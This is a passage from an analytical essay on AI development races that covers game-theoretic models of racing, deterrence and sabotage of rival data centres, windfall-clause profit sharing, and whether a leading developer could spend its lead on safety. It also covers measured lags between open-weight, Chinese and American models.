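To reflect their doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the value of mutual restraint, and the value of both racing from 2 to 1, because of the added danger. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that racing no longer always does better than holding back. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse, so any doubt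 that the rival will hold back is enough to favour it. Restraint would be the better reply to restraint only if racing alone were worth less than 3, which would make the game a stag hunt.

### Being stronger and getting one's way

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to world domination, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome them. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage the missiles, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. As a small example of what better technology can do, he cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles.

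If the winner of the race stopped 99 percent of a rival's 300 nuclear warheads, the remaining three could still destroy three cities. To disarm a nuclear power, the winner would need to do much better than that, and on the first try. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think a state lagging in AI could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to keep the ability to strike back. Neither side can prove its case about weapons that nobody has invented yet, but the side that needs near-perfect success has more to prove.

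Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, also argues in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that a much stronger country may still fail to make others obey it. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. The small population of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, has driven off outsiders who tried to make contact, using stone-age technology. The island isn't a very good test, since industrial countries have little to gain there. And a winner that only wanted to stop its rival from building ASI wouldn't need to govern the rival.

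But the winner would have to be willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to prevent the Soviet Union from getting its own. Mateusz adds that the United States didn't strike Moscow in the 1950s. Perhaps a government with a bloodless way to disarm its rival would be less restrained.

People disagree about how bad it would be for everyone else if somebody did come to dominate the world. Alexander argues that a superintelligence would create so much wealth that the winner could let everyone live as they liked. He says that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. He admits that this relies on the owner not being a sadist. Aschenbrenner sees the impossibility of revolt as a danger, because dictatorships have ended when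 soldiers changed sides or people rebelled, and a perfectly obedient robot army would prevent both. A ruler with nothing to fear from his subjects may have less reason to jail them, but he also has no need to listen to them. It seems reasonable for a state to set its enmity towards such a winner well above zero. Enmity between two companies in the same country should be much lower, since the loser would normally lose customers rather than its freedom.

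### What would show who is right

We can't tell from a steady lag between the leader and its followers whether the leader could dominate. Wildeford and Delaney cite China's lag of about six months as a reason to doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a country whose AIs took over the research entirely could then leap ahead. A six-month lag can mean a small gap in capability or a huge one, depending on how fast the leader is moving, as the example of the two developers showed.

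Watching what happens as AIs take over more of the research would be more informative. If progress keeps accelerating, and the leader's systems can do important things that followers can't reproduce even after stealing or distilling a model, the winner-take-all view gains support. If each acceleration fades because chips or slow experiments hold everyone up, and followers soon match the leader, Alexander's comparison with the stealth bomber looks more accurate. A reliable way to track nuclear submarines would be a strong sign that a decisive military advantage was possible, because deterrence depends on those submarines staying hidden.

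### Rivals who won't let anyone finish

Rivals might fear a decisive advantage so much that they would attack a project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence regime based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. When a state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that fails, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. A state that expects this has less reason to make the bid.

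A made-up example shows how much the threat can reduce the value of the prize. Suppose dominance is worth 1 to the state that gets it and a wrecked project is worth 0. If rivals stop half of all attempts, an attempt is worth 0.5 on average. If each attempt also has a 5 percent chance of starting a war ten times as bad as dominance is good, that average falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, which is 0. The threat matters most when the prize is large, because a state that expects to fall only slightly behind has no good reason to risk a war.

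The obvious objection is that trying to be first could start a war. According to an article in AI Frontiers, if China believed the United States was about to build ASI, it could either accept permanent subordination or try a limited strike and hope that the Americans didn't retaliate with full force. The article cites John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even.

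Wildeford and Delaney think that sabotage would deter less reliably than nuclear weapons do. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it isn't clear which step should provoke an attack. A state may also hide or move its data centres, and it can rebuild the ones it loses. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of carrying out the threat. They also describe the opposite strategy, in which the leading state hardens its data centres and promises massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them.

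Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI systems might harden software so well that cyberattacks stop being useful, leaving missiles as the only threat. A state could then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. They also point out that sabotage doesn't stop better algorithms and chips from spreading. Eventually a developer may not need a huge, vulnerable data centre, so deterrence would only temporarily remove the prize for being first.

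Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this danger comes from the race itself. States will spy on each other's projects and prepare to attack them with or without a written doctrine, and it's safer if they discuss in advance what would provoke them. MAIM also works by stopping a project rather than by punishing an attack, so the victim doesn't have to know who sabotaged it. They suggest fully autonomous AI research as a red line, because they expect it to take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to respond. They add that vague red lines can also deter, since nobody has tested how the US would respond by taking down its power grid.

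Their reply about the race is partly right, because a terrified rival might attack under any doctrine. But they also want governments to become more accepting of such attacks, and officials who see bombing a data centre as self-defence may be quicker to do it. The proposed line is also easy to cross gradually. Companies already use AI heavily in AI research, and a rival would struggle to tell from outside when the last human had stopped making the decisions.

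Stealing a model's weights may be a less dangerous way to get some of the same effect. One reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts this as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft also gives more actors access to a powerful system.

### Sharing the winnings

Competitors can also shrink the prize by agreeing to share it. Under a *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI firms promise to give much of any extremely large profits to good causes. The original purpose was fairness, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found that the promise could also make the race safer.

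They start from an existing model in which safety precautions slow a developer down. The leader chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a catastrophe if it wins. When everybody knows how capable everybody else is, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead in capability over the next developer and *e* is enmity. A larger lead leaves more room for safety, and more enmity leaves less.

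Now suppose that every firm pledges a share τ of the winnings. Let *d* measure how much a firm minds when the money goes to good causes. At 0 the firm likes this as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it minds as much as it would mind a catastrophe. The firms then behave as if their enmity were only

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*),

and the leader divides its lead by this smaller number instead. Sharing makes the race safer because the winner and the losers end up closer together.

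If the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, safety without a pledge is 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent, so a catastrophe is more likely than not. If the firms pledge half their winnings (τ = 0.5), enmity falls to 0.5 × 0.5/0.8, or about 0.31, and safety rises to 64 percent. The leader's average payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times what the winnings are still worth to it, 1 − τ*d*.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Chosen safety | Leader's average payoff |
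|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 48% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 64% | 0.51 |
| 71% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging about 71 percent of the prize, the smallest share that brings full safety. It gives away most of the prize but is much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. The runner-up's payoff also rises, from 0.20 to 0.57.

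A firm will refuse to sign the pledge if it dislikes the good causes too much. When the firms know each other's capabilities, a worthwhile pledge exists as long as *d* is no more than 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the safety the leader would have chosen without one. Here *s* is 40 percent, so the limit is about 0.71. If *s* were 10 percent, the limit would be about 0.91. Firms should therefore be more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. To stop firms from waiting for others to go first, Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has joined.

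It's much less clear that the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely have a reason to leave the agreement during the race, although the leader may want to weaken a generous pledge. But once the race is over and the AI has turned out to be safe, paying costs the winner money without making it any safer. They acknowledge that the winner might also be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If its rivals expect this, they will treat the pledge as worthless, and their enmity will return to its original level.

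This is an even bigger problem between states, because a share of the profits won't reassure a government that fears conquest. In the passage that Mateusz quotes, Amodei's plan is for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI in exchange for support. A country that accepted would then depend on the coalition's goodwill, unless it could still hold the coalition to its promise, for example with a nuclear deterrent that still worked or the ability to shut down the coalition's data centres.

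## Whether a lead can be spent on safety

A developer that takes the danger more seriously than its rivals do can accept that losing control would make victory worthless and still decide to race. If it gets ahead, it can stop when its AI becomes dangerous, use its lead to make the AI safe, and still finish first. If it holds back, a less careful rival finishes first. Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for an American lead includes a version of this argument, in which a country that is well ahead can give up part of its lead for alignment work.

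This is the most serious reply to the futility argument, because it treats the difficulty of control as a reason to hurry. It works only if all of the following are true:

- The careful developer gets the lead.
- The lead is long enough for the safety work.
- The developer does slow down when the time comes.
- The extra months make the AI much safer.
- Its racing hasn't made its rivals go faster.

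Safety testing takes time, which makes it harder to get the lead. In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race (CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and Amodei thinks the delay was commercially costly. But Anthropic now has the top-ranked public model, so caution doesn't rule out leading.

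It's harder to tell which developer is the careful one. If three companies each think the other two are reckless, the argument gives all three a reason to race, although at most one of them can be the most careful.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

People who want to lead often add that slowing down wouldn't help much, because safety research depends on having the most advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons to believe this. First, researchers need to align systems that match or exceed humans in many fields, and it is often hard to know whether a result about a weaker model will hold for a stronger one. Second, advanced models can do alignment research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher as good as a human and use it to align more powerful systems. Google DeepMind hopes that future AI will improve human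 oversight or even replace the need for it. Amodei gave a more practical reason in the CFR interview, saying that developers don't really know what a model can do until a million people are using it.

The argument for leading depends on the claim that researchers can do better safety work on the finished system than on today's models. The careful developer has to finish its safety work before its rival deploys an unsafe AI, and getting to AGI sooner doesn't postpone that deadline. It only lets researchers spend more of the remaining time with the finished system. If they could do the same work just as well on today's models, getting there sooner wouldn't give them any extra time.

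The claim is plausible, but it supports having access to good models rather than racing to build them. Researchers also need time with each model, and faster progress gives them less. They can study a fairly advanced system without working for the leader, because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind. Those three months could matter a lot if capabilities leap suddenly, but the leader would then have an unfamiliar system and very little time to understand it, as Katzke and Futerman warn.

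A developer could get more safety work done during a short lead by using AI to do the research. If AI made safety research ten times faster, three months would be enough for work that takes 30 months at today's pace. But the developer would be relying on a system it hasn't yet aligned to work out how to align the next one. Some of the work, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use, also can't go ten times faster. And the same AI could speed up capabilities research, so the leader would have to keep choosing to use it for safety.

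### How long leads are now

Raschka measured the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Epoch AI used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, compared DeepSeek V4 with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields.

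| Comparison | Lag | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model behind best closed model | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models behind best closed models, on average | 4 months | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model behind best closed models, cybersecurity only | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| Chinese models behind American models, on average | 7 months (range 4–14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
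| DeepSeek V4 behind leading American models | About 8 months | Spring 2026 | CAISI |

These lags depend on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. After 29 days, its lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind.

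The size of the measured lead depends even more on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

A small overall lag can also hide a big gap in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind overall, but in a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), it failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the most capable models managed it in 20 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Even so, AISI estimated in July that open-weight models' lag on cyberattacks had narrowed to four to seven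 months, from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Some measures show hardly any gap between the United States and China. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). We can't turn that percentage into months without knowing how fast scores were rising. The gap may grow again. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

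The leading American laboratories are much closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months this year, which corresponds to 8 points on the index, so a 3-point gap is roughly six weeks.

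Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174. Five points would be a lead of about two and a half months, but OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and the two models now hold the top two places on the index. Much of Anthropic's lead may therefore have come from releasing first. Different companies also lead in different fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software.

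How much time the leader has for safety work depends on which competitors would refuse to pause. If all the top American companies would pause at the point of danger, the leader could use their shared lead of roughly three to eight months over Chinese developers. If even one of those companies wouldn't pause, the leader may have only a few weeks.

### How long the safety work might take

Nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take to make AGI or superintelligence safe. The published figures are mostly targets or assumptions. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 with the goal of solving the main technical problems within four years, but disbanded it in 2024. Tegmark's "couple of decades" is how long he thinks AGI would be worth waiting for, not a forecast of the research time. Bostrom's recommended delays, from nothing to more than 15 years, rest on levels of risk and rates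 of progress that he assumed. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a number of years in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*.

These figures are too weak to show that a lead of six months, or even two years, would be enough. But we can work out how much a lead would help if safety research went at various speeds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent when the leader reaches AGI, and that it falls by a fixed proportion each year while the leader waits:

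| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 16.2% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 14.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 11.2% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

If the risk halves each year, a three-month lead would reduce it only from 20 percent to about 17, while the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would reduce it to between 10 and 5 percent. If the risk instead falls by 90 percent a year, a three-month lead would cut it almost in half. A short lead therefore makes little difference unless safety research goes extremely fast near the end, perhaps because AI does most of it.

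### Three months against six

Suppose a careful developer will reach AGI in 12 months and a careless rival in 15. Making the AI safe takes six months of work on the finished system, and the rival will deploy without doing any. The careful developer would be ready in month 18, three months after the rival deploys. It could deploy in month 15 with half the work done, or finish the work and let the rival's unsafe AI come first.

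It might try to double its lead instead. To arrive in month 9, it has to do 12 months of work in 9, which means going a third faster. Whether this helps depends on the rival:

| Who goes a third faster | Careful developer arrives | Rival arrives | Time with the finished system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Only the careful developer | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
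| Both | Month 9 | Month 11.25 | 2.25 months |
| Only the rival | Month 12 | Month 11.25 | None |

The plan works if the rival ignores the sprint, but if the rival matches it, the careful developer ends up with a shorter lead than it started with. The deadline also comes almost four months sooner, so researchers lose time to prepare on weaker models. But a developer that expects its rival to speed up anyway still has a reason to sprint, because it would otherwise lose its lead altogether.

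Both could also slow down. If each took a third longer, they would arrive in months 16 and 20. The lead would grow to four months. That would still give researchers less than six months with the finished system, but they would have five more months in total and could do more of the preparation beforehand.

The rival may speed up without deciding to. If it progresses by distilling the leader's models and copying its methods, it speeds up when the leader does, and the lead stays at about three months however hard the leader works. The leader could keep its best models private, but it would then lose sales that help pay for its research and the chance to learn from a million users.

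### Whether the leader would stop

To spend its lead on safety, the leader would have to stop when it is most successful, with a rival close behind and investors waiting for the next model. It raced to keep a careless rival from winning, and that is also a reason not to stop. It can't see its rivals' private models, so it may suspect that its lead is shorter than it appears from public scores. If AI improves gradually, the leader can also keep delaying, telling itself each time that the next model won't be the dangerous one.

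Companies sometimes delay releases for safety, as Anthropic did with its first Claude. But a company may believe it would lose far more by delaying AGI than the customers it would lose by delaying a chatbot. Companies have already struggled to keep smaller safety commitments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing power to the Superalignment team's work.

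A developer can make its promise more believable by naming in advance the conditions under which it will take precautions. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, for example, requires stricter security and deployment measures as its models become more dangerous. Amodei said that other companies followed within a few months, and he sees this as evidence that a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour. Such influence would be a benefit of leading that doesn't require a long lead, but it may not last. Axios reported in 2026 that AI companies were retreating from their safety pledges.

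### Where each side sees the weakest link

Supporters of leading worry mostly that the lead will be too short, which they think chip controls and better security could fix.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails even with a long lead, because the extra months wouldn't make AI safe. They give today's researchers "almost no chance of success", partly because nobody can learn from mistakes with superintelligence. A supporter could answer that the leader could stop at a weaker system, make mistakes that people survive, and apply the lessons to the next one. But this answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety research needs frontier models. If results from today's models may not hold for AGI, results from AGI may not hold for superintelligence either.

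Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more weight on how rivals respond. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a country can influence what its opponent does. Supporters of racing can point to DeepSeek, which Amodei described as the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the top American laboratories. Its success shows that Chinese developers can follow closely, but not that they would go just as fast if the leader slowed down, particularly if they have been learning from the leader's models.

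For a single company in late 2026, the most immediate problem seems to be how short its lead is. A company that is six weeks ahead and stops for six months will lose its lead after six weeks, unless its closest rivals stop too. The United States as a whole has more time it could use for safety, but only if its companies pause together.

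## How competition lowers safety

A careful developer can lose to a reckless one, but a race can be dangerous even if nobody in it is reckless. If precautions take time, two developers that both fear a catastrophe may each give up some safety to stay ahead of the other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a model that many later ones build on, including the windfall-clause model of Bova and colleagues. It works like this:

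- There are *n* teams. Each gets a capability at random, and every value from 0 to μ is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first.
- The winner avoids a catastrophe with probability *s*. The losers' safety makes no difference.

Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety of 0.9, while another has a capability of 1.2 and chooses 0.5. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the less capable team wins, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent.

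Payoffs run from 0 to 1 as before, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. The most capable possible team is μ ahead of the least capable possible one, and a team can gain at most 1 by dropping all its precautions. If μ is close to 0, almost any team can win by dropping its precautions, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

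### What each team chooses

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* and letting an equally safe rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the cut gains the team ε × *se*/μ. It also costs ε/*n*, because the team's extra carelessness matters only if it wins. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

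*s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not anyone else's, a weak team has more reason to cut corners than a strong one. It seldom wins, so its carelessness seldom does harm, and a small cut in safety raises its slim chance of winning by a large proportion.

To find out how much each team cuts, suppose that safety is some multiple *m* of capability. Scores then rise by 1 − *m* for each unit of capability, so a cut of ε lets a team overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *m*) higher than its own. This raises its chance of winning by a proportion (*n* − 1)ε/((1 − *m*)*x*). Winning is again worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival, and *s* is *mx*, so the gain equals the cost when *me*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *m*. Solving for *m* gives

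*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Finally, suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader then worries only about the runner-up, which is behind by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to go just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can be as safe as it likes until the runner-up would rather win, which gives the formula from the windfall-clause model:

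*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The runner-up could win by lowering its safety to 0.3, but winning would then be worth 0.3, the same as losing (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − *s*, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. Writing *K* for *en* − *e* + 1, the formulas are:

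| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ is at least *en* |
| Only their own | *x*/*K* | *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) if μ is at least *K*; otherwise 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ), without the last term if μ is below *e* |

### Enmity, numbers and knowledge

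Here are the results for μ = 2, where the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

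Lower enmity makes the race safer because losing is less bad for each team. When two teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, the leader needs a lead of 1 to be completely safe, which it has in only 25 percent of races. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader needs a lead of 0.5, which it has in 56 percent of races.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but the reason depends on whether capabilities are known. If nobody knows any capabilities, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by about half a percentage point, whether it has one rival or four. The team faces the extra risk it took only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 50 percent with one rival but 20 percent with four. If everyone's capabilities are known, extra teams shrink the leader's average lead, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

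If teams know only their own capability, adding teams has two opposite effects. A team of a given capability takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals. At an enmity of 1, for example, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety of 50 percent against one rival and only 20 percent against four. But the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and more capable teams take more precautions. At μ = 2, the first effect is much larger.

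The second effect can outweigh the first when capability matters more. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. The winner cuts corners on safety more often with five teams, in 24 percent of races rather than 14 percent. But it tends to be a strong team that cuts only a little, so its average chance of causing a catastrophe when it does cut corners is 17 percent rather than 33 percent. The difference is bigger at μ = 6, where the chance of catastrophe is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. I wouldn't base a policy on this because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, splitting teams up to use this effect would require them to forget what they knew about each other.

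The researchers were most surprised by how teams' knowledge of capabilities affects safety. Teams that know nothing about their position choose a safety level that suits the average case. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut back on safety. If teams know everyone's capability, two excellent teams that are closely matched take hardly any precautions, although neither would have taken risks if it had known only its own capability.

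At low enmity, however, a race in which everyone's capability is known can be safer than one in which teams know only their own. With two teams and an enmity of 0.1, the leader needs a lead of 0.1 to avoid cutting corners, and in 90 percent of races it has that lead and can see it. If the teams can't see each other's capability, any team with a capability below 1.1 still cuts corners. In later models, publishing capabilities usually makes a race safer.

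### What the model leaves out

Each team in this model chooses its level of safety once, and then the race ends. Real developers can speed up when a rival releases something impressive or stop after an accident, and so can firms in newer models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The teams also can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium. Teams don't get better at safety during the race, and their capability depends on luck rather than spending.

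The model also has no separate number for how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. At an enmity of 1 the two are equally bad, so the 42 percent in the table overstates the danger for most developers. Suppose a developer values a safe win at 1, defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −9. On the model's scale, where a catastrophe is 0 and a safe win is 1, defeat is worth 0.9, so the developer's enmity is only 0.1. With two such developers, the chance of catastrophe is at most 10 percent. A government that sees defeat as the end of its country is much closer to the top row of the table.

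In the model, some team always builds the AI, however bad a catastrophe would be. A team can't drop out, and the teams can't all decide that the technology isn't worth having. We can therefore use the model to study how dangerous a race is once it has begun, but not to judge whether the teams should have entered it.

### When developers buy their capability

In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), a firm's performance depends on its spending rather than on luck. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a firm with three times its only rival's performance wins 75 percent of the time. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get 0. In a catastrophe, every firm loses *d*, which can be large enough to make this outcome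 far worse than losing the race.

In this setup, expensive chips slow everyone down, but they also make safety research more expensive. Whether they make AI safer overall depends on three numbers. The first two, α and β, measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with more computing power. The third, θ, measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises. If the firms are identical, a higher chip price makes their AI safer when θ is greater than α/β and less safe when θ is smaller.

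Suppose α = β = 0.5, so that the threshold is 1, and firms get four times as much computing power but divide it in the same proportions. The odds of avoiding a catastrophe are then multiplied by 4 to the power of (α − θβ), so they halve if θ is 2 and rise by about 40 percent if θ is 0.5. Export controls or a tax on chips could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for AGI.

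Jensen and colleagues mention early evidence that as language models get larger, they become harmless at about the same rate as they become helpful. But a chatbot that avoids harmful answers is a long way from a superintelligence that people can control. θ can also be low or even negative if customers insist on safety. Few people would buy a fast self-driving car that kept crashing, so its maker faces less of a trade-off between safety and sales.

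Governments can also subsidise one firm's computing power. If firms care only about who wins, a large enough subsidy makes the race as safe as desired, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured firm can devote substantial resources to safety. If firms also want AGI sooner for its own sake, even one with no serious rivals will keep some of its resources for speed. A small subsidy, however, can make the race less safe.

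In this model, a government subsidy is often safer if it goes to the less careful firm. When one firm thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as its rival does, this is true for many values of the model's other parameters. A subsidy to the careful firm puts its rival behind, and the rival cuts corners to catch up. If the careless firm gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure to cut corners, and the careful firm won't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

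The result is more intuitive if being careful means believing that safety is hard. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe, it is better to help the firm that knows safety is hard. But if the two firms differ only a little, helping the more careful one often backfires. This is a problem for the plan of getting a careful developer into the lead. Supporters of that plan tend to ask how long the lead would be, not how the developer in second place would react. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

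### How many competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied how competition affects a race in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They found that when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

They also found that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to benefit on average only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms are so careless that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to lose more than it gains, but they keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so it may as well stay in and hope to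 win.

Competition could explain why some AI executives warn that the technology might kill everyone and then spend billions on building it. They could do both without being foolish or lying about the danger. Competition could also explain why a company would ask to be regulated, since a rule that binds everyone lets it be safer without falling behind. But an executive who was exaggerating the danger to attract investors might behave the same way, so we can't tell from the behaviour which explanation is right.

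The critical number also determines whether more resources improve safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the chance of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety, but raises it when there are more. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, rather than just restricting everyone's chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety first, because private firms might slow down in response. Having fewer firms also has drawbacks, including higher prices and more power in one company's hands.

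*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding a laboratory to the race. In the model, each laboratory chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and keeps that share throughout a "takeoff". The takeoff starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

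| Laboratories | Share spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The row for three laboratories is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would choose 50 percent. The model's results are the differences between that row and the others. The last row covers both four and five laboratories because in both cases each laboratory keeps only the required 5 percent of its computing power for safety and uses the rest for capabilities.

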